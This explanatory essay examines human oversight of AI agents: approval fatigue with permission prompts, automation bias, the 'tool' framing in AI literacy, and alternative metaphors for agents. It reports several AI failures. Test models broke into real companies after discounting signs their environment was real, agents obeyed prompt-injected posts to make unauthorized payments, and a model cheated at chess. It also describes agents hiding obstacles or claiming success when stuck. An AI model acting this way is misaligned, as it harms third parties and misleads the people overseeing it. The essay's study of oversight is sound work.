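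The most common reason for interrupting an agent was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other users interrupted because they had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Preventing harm isn't a separate category, so the reasons don't show how often users interrupted to prevent it, though some of the corrections may have done so.

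The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This takes some of the burden off users, but an agent asks only when it registers uncertainty. The bills agent had a payment record and no sign of use, so it may not have registered any.

People seem to watch complex work less closely than simple work. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, humans appeared to have some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. These figures are estimates, because Anthropic had Claude classify the actions and couldn't see whether a person checked the work later.

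According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

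Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was announcing that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people with a real database to lose might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. They still missed six out of seven dangerous commands, so ordinary users are unlikely to catch most of them.

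The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. They may often have rejected them over matters of taste, but they were evidently reading them. A plan describes the agent's intended actions in terms a person can follow, while a permission request may show a single line of code. The man with the bills would have been much more likely to spot the pendant in a list of four proposed changes than in the fortieth of sixty requests.

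By June, 62% of users had already switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands at least once, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The automated check is clearly better than approving everything without reading it. In one internal case, it stopped an agent setting up read-only access to billing from using a role with full administrative control. But such a check is designed to catch dangerous actions, so it can miss an ordinary action, such as cancelling a subscription, that is dangerous only in a particular household.

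### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is psychologists' term for people's tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for themselves. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied it with a simulated flight task, giving some participants a computer aid that was usually right. Participants without the aid monitored the instruments better.

People with the aid missed problems that it failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. The man makes the first mistake if he never opens the insurance policy because the report doesn't mention a problem. He makes the second if he recognizes the alarm company's name in a list of unused subscriptions and approves the list anyway.

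Repetition probably explains part of the permission results too, since the testers did worse as the number of requests grew. A separate analysis by Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which gives them plenty of time to get into the habit of approving requests.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate. The operators' main remaining job is to watch a system that rarely fails, but Bainbridge cited research showing that people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

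When the system does fail, operators have to take over in unusual conditions, using skills they have had little chance to practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in operator training. The same irony applies to AI agents, since users learn less about how an agent goes wrong when it gets things right more often.

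Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person can't check each decision as it happens. At best, the person can judge whether the results seem acceptable. And automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, until the fault becomes too large to control. An agent can hide problems in the same way. If the airline's website rejects a form and the agent finds another way to submit it, the user may never learn that there was a problem.

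Plant operators had often done the job by hand, which gave them an advantage over many people who use agents. Someone who has an agent write software because she can't code has no such experience to fall back on. She can still notice that the finished program does something she didn't want, but she would probably miss that it stores her customers' passwords in an unprotected file.

### Break-ins during security tests

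Professionals can also misjudge what an agent is able to do. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed records of tests that measure how well its models can attack computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model reached the internet and broke into a real organization's systems. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by September.

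The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models attacked targets competently, as they were supposed to, so they hadn't failed the way a browser freezes or a program crashes. But nobody had asked them to break into real companies. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

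The conditions were unusual because the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products, but the oversight failed in a familiar way. The testers meant to give the models access only to a simulation but gave them much more. They also described the limit as a fact about the models' surroundings, and that description was false. A rule such as "stop if you find signs that a system is real" would have applied even though the configuration was wrong, but a model that discounted such signs might have broken it too.

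## Does the tool framing prepare people to oversee agents?

Even the professional testers whose models broke into real companies misjudged what their agents could reach. Most people who use agents will know far less about them, and many will have learned at school that AI is a tool. Some researchers argue that this sort of teaching leaves people badly prepared.

Nama (2026) makes the fullest version of the argument in *Agentic Literacy Debt*. Nama writes that AI literacy courses train people to evaluate what AI produces, but using an agent makes someone a principal, a person who has authorized another party to act for them. The courses assume that the user can see the result, reconsider before it has consequences, and stay in control. An agent with access to email and payments can violate all three assumptions at once. The paper is conceptual and has no data on whether people with different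 training oversee agents better.

Nama objects to much more than a word. Applied to the tool framing alone, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Schools teach people that AI is a tool without goals.
2. People's mental models guide what they check.
3. Overseeing an agent means anticipating steps that nobody specified.
4. A tool model does not lead people to anticipate those steps.
5. So people who learn that AI is a tool will oversee agents worse.

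### How strong the premises are

Schools do teach that AI is a tool, at least on paper, although the AILit Framework is less clear about whether AI has goals.

Nama adds that the major frameworks leave out delegation and oversight. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) similarly finds that AI literacy frameworks don't cover the supervisory skills engineers need. The final AILit Framework, which came out a month after Nama's paper, is a partial exception because it has a whole domain on dividing work between people and AI. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), a review for teacher education, found that existing frameworks largely overlook blind reliance on AI. All this evidence comes from documents, and nobody knows how many pupils conclude from their lessons that AI has no goals.

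Research on thermostats and electric circuits supports premise 2, that mental models guide what people check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with a coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people use the agent to write short Python programs and warned them that the supplied tests covered only basic functionality. In some tasks, they planted a defect that the tests didn't catch. One program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

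Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but they fixed the defect in only 28. In 26 of those 28, they had tested a risk specific to the task, so people evidently find the kinds of failure they can imagine.

But here they had to imagine a mistake about refunds, not a program pursuing a goal. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. So premise 2 is well supported, but a person's model of the job may matter more than their model of the AI. A good model also helps only while the person is paying attention, and people who approve request after request soon stop paying attention, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue".

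Premise 3 is close to true by definition, because an agent is a system that chooses its own steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) compares overseeing an AI agent with the cases studied in principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about delegation when one side knows more than the other. An employer can specify which actions an employee may take and ask for reports. She can also leave a lot unsaid, because employees learn it by growing up in the same society and talking to her. With an AI agent, she has to state the reasons for the task beforehand, in a form the agent can follow and she can inspect later.

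Some of an agent's steps come from instructions written by strangers. Nama describes prompt injection attacks, in which people put malicious instructions in public social media posts. Other people's agents processed the posts and made cryptocurrency payments that their owners hadn't authorized. Checking the agents' answers would not have prevented this.

Still, the premise doesn't require anyone to foresee particular steps, since a general limit on cancellations would have saved the alarm.

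Premise 4 is the weakest because it depends on what pupils take "tool" to mean, which researchers haven't measured. If pupils think it means that AI does only what its user makes it do, they have no reason to expect anything else. But they might think it means only that AI has no feelings, or that people are responsible for what it does.

Studies of real users offer weak evidence at best. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students try OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, send messages and run commands. Before starting, 15 of them listed security and unintended actions among their concerns. Yet when the agent planned a two-day schedule for them, eight were surprised that it had also saved a file. A general worry about unintended actions did not lead them to expect this one. But the researchers didn't ask whether the students thought of the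 agent as a tool, so their surprise may be unrelated to the tool framing.

People can also know that something is a machine and still expect it to make choices. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes a woman whose AI companion woke up on a schedule she knew about. She had once mentioned regretting a school she didn't attend, and after waking up one time, the companion searched the school's website. She believed that the schedule woke the companion but that the companion chose what to do. The professionals who expected an AI to "steamroll right ahead" had a similarly mixed picture.

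Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the lesson changes the mental model people use and the change lasts until they use an agent, perhaps years later. The short video presenting language models as tools did not detectably change how people rated the models' capacities. "Worse" also needs a comparison group, because pupils who learn that AI is a tool might oversee agents worse than pupils who learn about agents, but better than pupils who learn nothing about AI.

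The lack of evidence extends beyond the tool framing. According to interface, a European think tank, no published evidence shows that any AI literacy program meets the literacy requirement in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act. The conclusion is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that nobody has tested.

### "Tool" as a claim about responsibility

Defenders of the tool framing can reply that this argument rests on a misreading of their view. Margaryan uses the word "tool" to demand human control, and that demand applies no matter how many steps an agent chooses for itself. The framing may even improve oversight, because someone who expects to answer for an agent's actions has a reason to check them. Margaryan also warns that people who accept that AI is a tool must be careful not to depend on it too much.

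This is a good defense of the principle, but people who want to check an agent's work may not know where to look. One participant in the Python experiment had "understood the expected output but not all of the implementation", so they ran the tests and accepted the code. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that people can keep formal responsibility for an agent's work without understanding it well enough to exercise that responsibility. The man with the bills would readily admit that he was responsible for his household's contracts, but he could still read only the total.

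The objection also assumes that listeners understand "tool" as Margaryan means it. A teacher who wants pupils to know that people are responsible for what AI does can say so directly, and pupils are then less likely to mistake that statement for a prediction of what the AI will do.

### Whether good habits are enough

People may not need a concept of agency to oversee agents. If they divide work sensibly, set checkpoints and verify results, they may catch an agent's mistakes whatever they think it is. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends something like this for engineering students, treating supervision of an agent as ordinary engineering responsibility in a new workflow. In that workflow, engineers write a program's requirements as a contract for the agent, give it as few permissions as possible for security, and use version control to review and reverse its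 changes.

But engineers routinely limit permissions and plan for recovery, which most people have never had to learn to do. The same work begins by distinguishing AI that generates a response from AI that acts before a person has inspected every step. Engineering students learn the basic idea of an agent, even if they don't need a philosophical account of one.

The table shows how far the AILit Framework's competences cover the habits that oversight requires. It splits some of the six oversight tasks in two and adds two problems that agents create. The marks are based only on the competences and their activities, and a good teacher could cover more.

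| Oversight task | Closest AILit competence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which parts of a job to hand over | Break a problem into parts that AI could automate or support | Covered |
| State the goal and its limits | Direct generative AI to get feedback and refine results | Partly covered. Learners add constraints to a request for an answer, but don't rule out any actions |
| Grant only the access needed | None | Missing |
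| Follow progress | Monitor and evaluate AI use along the way | Partly covered. Learners set checkpoints, but the AI always waits for them |
| Step in | Monitor and evaluate AI use along the way | Partly covered. Learners know when to redirect AI, but not what stopping it could leave half done |
| Check the facts in what AI writes | Evaluate whether to accept, revise or reject AI output | Covered |
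| Check the effects in the world | Analyse how well the use of AI fits ethical principles | Partly covered. Learners discuss unintended effects, but don't look for things that AI has changed |
| Recognize actions that cannot be undone, and undo the others | None | Missing |
| Oversee several agents at once | Combine ideas using different types of AI | Missing. Learners combine the outputs of several systems themselves |
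| Guard against instructions from strangers | None | Missing |

Some of the framework's other pages help a little. Its collaboration skill has learners tell AI systems their goals and constraints, and think about which information they should share. Learners who do this might hesitate before giving an agent a bank password. But deciding what to tell a chatbot is different from deciding whether an agent may read a bank account, make payments from it, or both.

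Most of the gaps concern AI that acts. A teacher could fill them without using the word "agent", by explaining that some AI systems can send, buy and delete things. This partly supports the objection, because pupils may need only a few facts about what such systems do. But they do need those facts, since someone who thinks a system only writes text will see little reason to limit its access.

General advice to check the work is also less useful than it sounds. In 23 of the Python tasks with a hidden defect, participants' extra checks were generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its solution. Asking an agent to check itself can feel like supervision, but it leaves the agent to decide what might be wrong.

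### Whether a crude model is enough

People may be able to manage agents safely without knowing how they work, just as they drive cars without knowing how an engine works and keep their houses warm while wrongly believing that a thermostat works like a valve. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of ways to measure people's competence with AI, accepts that a person may manage an agent safely through a familiar workflow without being able to explain how the model is built. If so, it hardly matters that "tool" is a simplification.

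However, a driver's crude model includes the facts that matter most for safety, such as that a car keeps rolling when the driver looks away. The tool model may lack the equivalent fact that agents keep choosing steps while nobody is watching. Drivers also have licenses, standard controls and decades of safety engineering to make up for what they don't know. Agents are newer, and the same agent can do very different things depending on its permissions.

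Better design could make agents safer for people who have only a crude understanding of them. Anthropic's automated check already blocks many commands that people would have approved. But Nama complains that people typically grant an agent access through a single "Allow" button, with no explanation of what the agent can do with it or how to withdraw it.

Clearer displays don't always help, either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but weren't meaningfully more accurate. So for now, the objection works best for agents that can take only a few actions, all reversible.

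### Whether talk of agency does harm

Teaching people that AI is an agent might also cause problems. They might trust it as they would a competent assistant, or fear it. They might also accept "the AI did it" as an excuse from the company that built or used it. There is some evidence for each worry. People who read about an autonomous AI assumed it had feelings and found it slightly more threatening. Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot, and in the experiment by Carro and Lagnado, people blamed the user much less once the AI had chosen the means.

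This worry is most serious with AI companions. One user in *A Life of Its Own* said she knew AI had no consciousness, but it felt "more like a being with a soul". For someone like her, a lesson that stresses how independently AI can act might strengthen a feeling she already finds hard to resist.

But most of this evidence is about what an AI does rather than what people call it. Agents will still choose their own steps whatever schools call them, and users will have to decide who is to blame when something goes wrong. Pupils who have never discussed this may more readily accept a company's excuse. A teacher can explain in one lesson that an agent chooses its own steps, that it needn't feel anything to do so, and that the people who built and deployed it are still responsible for the result.

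After trying OpenClaw, 14 of the 20 students rated it more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and 18 rated it riskier. None refused to use it again, but nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks. That seems a sensible reaction to an agent, neither especially trusting nor especially fearful. But all 20 were computer science students, and Pochampally and colleagues let them use it only with made-up documents and a test email account.

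### Learning from use

People learn about most technology by using it, so a few school lessons might not matter much. Someone whose agent accepts an unwanted voucher will probably check more carefully next time, whatever she read on a classroom poster. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They didn't check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted.

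Between the rounds, though, the researchers had shown them which of their programs were faulty. An agent's user doesn't normally get such a report. The man whose agent cancelled the alarm, for example, may not find out until his mother falls. People learn from the failures they notice, but those in the study who missed a hidden defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so most had no idea that there was anything to learn.

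What people do learn may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a successful task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this result is tentative. It fits with the interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), where software practitioners tended to step back as their confidence in an agent grew. In the accompanying survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, but 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring. Only 26% watched which files it read.

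The objection weakens the case against the tool framing. If experience soon replaces whatever people learned at school, teaching them that AI is an agent rather than a tool would make little lasting difference. Early lessons would matter mainly for the first few jobs people give an agent. But that is also when people decide what the agent may access, and those decisions can last, since according to Nama people rarely revoke permissions they have granted.

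### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have taught one group that AI is a tool and another that it is an agent, then measured how well each group oversaw a real agent. The closest studies measured people's opinions of AI, as Pauketat and colleagues did, or how well people judged a chatbot's answers or finished documents.

The missing experiment would need five groups, because the word "tool" and the information that comes with it might have separate effects. Two groups would watch a lesson that calls AI a tool, and two would watch a lesson that calls it an agent. In each pair, one group's lesson would also explain that AI systems can take steps nobody asked for. All four lessons would be the same length and would teach that AI has no feelings and that people are responsible for what it does. The fifth group would watch a lesson on something else.

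Everyone would then supervise the same agent in a practice account with realistic emails, bills and files. It would follow a script, so that everyone faced the same problems:

- **A job with a wrong answer.** The agent's report gives the wrong date for a bill.
- **A job with a harmful extra step.** The agent gets a refund in the form of a voucher and deletes the emails about it, and its report mentions only that the case is closed.
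- **A job with a harmless extra step.** The agent saves a copy of a document and doesn't mention it.
- **A job with no problems.** This would show whether people interrupt an agent that is working well.

If the argument is right, people who learned only that AI is a tool should find the wrong date as often as others but miss the voucher more often. If they did worse on both, the lesson might just have been dull, and if they did as well as others on both, premise 4 would probably be false.

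Before each job, participants would predict what the agent might do, choose which accounts it could use and write down any limits. The researchers would record what participants approved, when they interrupted, which folders they opened afterwards and whether they reversed the harm. The predictions would show whether a lesson had changed participants' mental models, and the other measures would show whether this change had affected what they did.

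Asking people to rate their own skill would be a poor substitute for testing it. Verí combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own understanding of AI with their test scores. The average correlation was 0.055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All three studies came from the same research program, but they give little reason to trust self-ratings. Verí also found no validated test for individuals that covers the full set of skills needed to control an agent, including setting its permissions and recovering from errors. Researchers would therefore have to develop their own scoring and check that it was reliable.

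The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that a share *p*₁ of one group catches the voucher and a share *p*₂ of another does. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the shares were 40% and 20%, about 80 people per group would be enough. If they were 40% and 30%, each group would need about 350, or 1,750 people in all, somewhat more than in the largest experiment by Pauketat and colleagues. A small study that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence that there is none.

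Different results would favor different sides:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The group told only that AI is a tool misses the voucher more often than the group with no AI lesson | The tool framing does harm |
| Both groups told about unrequested steps do better, whichever word they heard | The information matters more than the word, and teachers could keep "tool" |
| The "agent" groups grant more access or check less | Talk of agency creates over-trust |
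| The "agent" groups interrupt the job that has no problems | Talk of agency makes people too wary |
| The groups differ at first but not after several more jobs | People learn what they need from use |

A single short lesson might have no effect even if years of schooling do, so the researchers should also run a version in schools. They could randomly assign whole classes to a term of lessons with one framing or the other, then test the pupils some months later. This version would cost more and need many classes, because pupils in the same class share a teacher and talk to each other. But it would better test the argument, which is about how people oversee an agent long after their lessons about AI.

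## Other ways to describe AI agents

If an experiment showed that calling AI a tool leaves people badly prepared for agents, teachers would need another way to describe it. Writers, researchers and companies have proposed at least seven. Most compare AI to something familiar, such as a coworker, a dog or a government office. People can then use what they know about the familiar thing to predict what AI will do, but some of what they know won't apply.

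Four questions help to judge the descriptions:

- Does it help people predict what an agent will do, including steps nobody asked for?
- Does it avoid suggesting that the agent has feelings?
- Does it keep people responsible for what the agent does?
- Can a child understand it?

"Tool" does fairly well on the last three questions, about feelings, responsibility and simplicity, but badly on the first, about prediction. A replacement should help people predict more of what an agent will do without doing much worse on the other three. Researchers have tested hardly any of these descriptions on children or on people using real agents, so most of the answers rest on argument.

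### Employee or delegate

A manager's expectations of an employee fit an AI agent far better than people's expectations of a hammer do. The manager expects the employee to choose many of the steps in a task, but she also expects to have to explain the task, limit what he can spend and review the result.

Economists have spent half a century studying what goes wrong when one person, the principal, has another, the agent, act for her. This principal-agent problem arises from hidden information, hidden action and differing aims. Suppose a woman hires a real estate agent to sell her house, and he will personally keep 1.5% of the price. He knows better than she does what the house is worth (hidden information), and she can't see how hard he looks for buyers (hidden action). An offer comes in at $300,000, but he thinks two more weeks of showings would bring $310,000. Waiting would earn her over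 $9,000 more after all commissions but earn him only $150 more (differing aims), so he tells her the offer is a good one.

In general, he gains from carrying on only if

*s* × Δ*P* > *c*

where *s* is his share of the price, Δ*P* is the increase he expects and *c* is what the extra work costs him. Real sellers seem to lose money this way. The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson studied nearly 100,000 home sales near Chicago. They reported in 2008 that real estate agents kept their own homes on the market about nine and a half days longer than their clients' homes and sold them for about 3.7% more.

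The same problem can arise when an AI agent handles a refund. The agent has read the airline's policy, which the user hasn't, and it may take forty steps while she is asleep. It earns no commission, but its training may have made it more likely to finish a task and report success than to stop and report that it is stuck. The company that sells it may also profit from steering her toward particular airlines or shops.

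The usual remedies work less well on AI. An employer can pay an employee for results or rely on his wish to keep his job, but an AI agent has no career to protect, and it can't pay damages or go to prison. An agent also exists in many copies, so a flaw in a popular model can affect a million mailboxes on the same day, whereas a confused employee harms one employer. Someone who asks a second copy for another opinion may get the same mistake again. One advantage of copies is that a company can give an agent a thousand practice jobs before it gets a real one.

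Comparing an AI agent to a human worker is most misleading about errors. An employer can safely assume that someone who understands insurance contracts also knows that an old woman's alarm pendant matters more than a gym membership. An AI agent's abilities don't go together in the same way, so when it does one task brilliantly, that is weaker evidence than it would be for a person that it will do the next one well.

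In many countries, employers are liable for what employees do at work, which helps keep somebody responsible. But employees also get blamed, and in the bank-hacking experiment people already blamed the user less when the AI had chosen the means. Calling the AI an employee might lead people to blame the user even less.

A delegate acts on someone's behalf but needn't be an employee. The psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished three ways in which people exercise agency: individually, collectively, and by proxy, when others act for them. Tench (2026), in *Agency-Centered Framework for AI Literacy*, published by Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving, counts AI agents among these proxies. The framework combines the three kinds of agency with three kinds of literacy, which are about how AI works, how the companies behind it make money, and what a person's own values and goals are. Of the nine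 resulting topics, three concern proxies:

- knowing what AI can and can't do, and how design choices and policies shape people's options
- recognizing hidden incentives in AI tools, platform settings and policies
- noticing when AI agents, people or policies uphold or compromise one's values

Proxy agency belongs to the person who acts through somebody else, so a teacher who agrees with Margaryan that machines have no agency could still use the idea. Hidden incentives are much the same as the differing aims that economists worry about. The framework's main weakness is that it has learners notice when an agent goes against their values but doesn't mention limiting beforehand what the agent can do.

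Children can probably understand delegation better than employment. A girl who has sent her little brother to the store with $20 for snacks knows that he may spend it all on candy.

### Teammate

Companies such as Asana and Microsoft already present their AI agents as teammates, according to *Teammate or tool?*, Hoffa's Purdue University article about the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson. Calling an agent a teammate implies that people should share information with it, divide up the work and expect it to take some initiative, all of which is good advice.

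Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at least once a week and asked how far each considered it a tool, a support or a teammate. Employees who saw AI more as a teammate also credited it with more agency and more experience. Those who credited it with more agency also found it more useful, easier to use and more reliable. These are correlations, so people may come to see AI as a teammate because it works well for them.

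The researchers then had 505 students read about an AI joining their team, described to half of them as a tool and to the other half as a teammate. Calling the AI a teammate made students see more agency and more experience in it, and seeing more agency made them more willing to work with it. But the label also made them less willing to work with it for some other reason, and this effect was larger.

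| Outcome | Effect of "teammate" through perceived agency | Effect left over after allowing for perceived mind |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as useful | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Expecting it to be easy to work with | +0.09 | −0.42 |
| Intending to work with it | +0.13 | −0.35 |

The two effects can offset each other, so a simple comparison of the groups can make the label look harmless. For two of the three outcomes, the label correlated significantly with the answers only after the researchers controlled for perceived mind. They suggest that "teammate" may make people feel their jobs are threatened, but they didn't test this. The negative effect also didn't appear consistently across their studies. The researchers recommend words such as "support" or "assistant", which may bring some of the benefits with fewer risks.

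All these studies measured how well people accept an agent, which is a poor guide to how well they oversee it. A label that makes people happier to work with an agent may also make them less inclined to check it. Harris-Watson and colleagues cite a 2022 definition under which an AI counts as a teammate only if it can make decisions with little or no human oversight. People who took the word in that sense would risk letting an agent act unchecked, which oversight is meant to prevent.

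Calling an AI agent a teammate is misleading to children, who know from sports that teammates care whether they win. If the airline offered a voucher that nobody could use, a human teammate would probably object because he would want his friend to get her money back.

### Animal

The robot ethicist Kate Darling prefers to compare robots with animals, which are not much like people but have worked for them for thousands of years. Darling's *The New Breed* (2021) applies the comparison to work, responsibility, companionship and rights. In *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, Darling tells Kozlov that animals can sense, make decisions and learn. Yet nobody thinks an ox will replace the farmer, and the two work well together because each can do things the other can't.

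The comparison helps people predict an agent's behavior in a way Darling's interviewers don't mention. Animal trainers know that an animal learns whatever gets it the reward, which may not be what the trainer intended. At a marine center in Mississippi, trainers gave dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they brought from the pool. One dolphin, Kelly, kept a sheet of paper under a rock and tore off a small piece whenever she wanted a fish. An AI researcher would call this specification gaming, but the story is easy to understand without the term.

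The comparison also works well for responsibility. In the 15th century, people put animals on trial and appointed attorneys for them, as InsideHook recounts from Darling's book. Courts gave this up because animals can't bear human responsibility, and Darling thinks robots can't either. In 2016 a committee of the European Parliament suggested a legal status that would have made robots liable for harm instead of their makers, but nothing came of it. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The New Breed*, Darling blames companies' decisions rather than robots. Many legal systems are also stricter with people who keep tigers than with people who keep dogs, and they could similarly vary the rules for agents according to how much harm each could do.

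The main problem with comparing AI agents to animals is that animals have feelings. A child who is told that an AI agent is like a dog will reasonably conclude that it gets lonely. Kozlov describes a family who named their robot vacuum cleaner Felix and cheered when it finished cleaning, even though nobody had told them it was like a pet. *New Breed* (2023), a journal review of the book, also questions whether people's ethically inconsistent relationship with animals is something to copy.

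Animals also differ from AI agents in what they can do. As Darling told Science Friday, nobody can dictate an email to an animal. Agents can also use bank passwords, which animals can't. And a dog usually growls before it bites, while an agent may accept a voucher without warning.

### Institution and normal technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models belong in the same category as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to compare them to any individual creature. A market price compresses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number. A large model similarly compresses an enormous amount of human writing and lets people rearrange it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. People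 imagine a single character behind the text because stories have always used characters, such as Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit, to pass on information. The researchers call chatbots the successors of these characters.

The comparison with a bureaucracy is unusually useful for predicting one kind of mistake. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) explains that training a model to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare situations, and that the model may give no sign when it is in one. Most adults have met this problem in a bureaucracy, where forms are designed for common cases and someone whose case doesn't fit gets the wrong letter. The agent that cut the household's bills made a similar mistake when it put the alarm pendant among the unused subscriptions. The comparison also shows that something can act without feeling, as a government office does when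 it stops a person's benefits.

However, Farrell and colleagues meant the comparison as an argument against seeing large models as agents. They contrasted the models with "more agentive systems", such as some in robotics, which they thought were very far from human abilities. Their argument was easier to make in March 2025 than it is now, when developers routinely turn the same models into agents. Farrell and Shalizi still reject the idea that large models are on their way to becoming agents with motives of their own. They may be right about the motives, but an agent can take actions that a library catalog can't, such as canceling a contract, and the person overseeing the agent has to deal with what it does.

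Bureaucracies are also notorious for making it hard to find out who is responsible. And they are less familiar to children than libraries are, since few seven-year-olds have filled in a form.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to powerful technologies such as electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as something people can and should keep under control, and their description comes with more practical advice on oversight than any other. They think that having a human approve every action is an extreme method, because the human either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to competitors who skip the step. The experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code supports their claim about approving without checking.

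Instead, they recommend methods from other kinds of engineering:

- **Least privilege:** give a system only the access its task requires.
- **Reversible actions:** design the system so that people can undo the changes it makes.
- **Fail-safes:** make sure that it goes into a safe state when it malfunctions.
- **Circuit breakers:** stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit.
- **Monitoring and auditing:** watch for unexpected behavior, and test regularly whether it does what it should.

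They also expect specifying tasks to become a larger part of people's jobs. They point out that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much of the effort goes into saying exactly what you want. They assign the main responsibility for preventing accidents to developers and the organizations that use AI.

Their prediction about agents that take instructions too literally is weaker. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They conclude that any system without common sense would fail on small tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

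This account reasonably describes how a careful organization adopts technology, and it may well hold for power stations, but it fits households less well. The man with the bills ran no trial before he connected his bank account. A trial might not have been enough anyway, because an agent can handle fifty ordinary subscriptions correctly and then mishandle an unusual one. Also, OpenAI's o1-preview was already publicly available when researchers caught it cheating at chess, so companies don't always fix such behavior before they release a model.

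"Normal technology" is also a poor description for a classroom poster, because even experts often misunderstand the word "normal." *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, objects to seeing AI as "merely a new tool" that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Audrey Watters, who writes about education, rejects the phrase for different reasons in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a November talk. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was still explaining that AI isn't like a hammer or a toothbrush.

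### Role-player

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and his colleagues Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Nature* in 2023 that a chatbot is playing a role. The model has learned from a huge number of conversations and stories, and it produces whatever the character in the current conversation would plausibly say next. People can then use ordinary words like "believes" and "wants" about the character without supposing that the model believes or wants anything.

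They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot may not have settled on one. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. The character appears to have had an object in mind all along, but nothing in the conversation had fixed which one.

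Describing an agent as a role-player is most useful when the agent explains itself. Someone who pictures a role-player will take "I'm sorry, I misread the airline's offer" as something a helpful assistant would say, and will check the sent folder to find out what happened. The description also suggests that an agent's behavior depends on the part it is playing. This may help explain why Anthropic's models attacked real companies so recklessly after testers told them they were in a simulation.

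Children understand that an actor who cries on stage may be happy, and that a real person is playing the part. Shanahan and colleagues think there may be nobody behind an AI's character, only a system that can produce many characters and has no character of its own, which is much harder to imagine.

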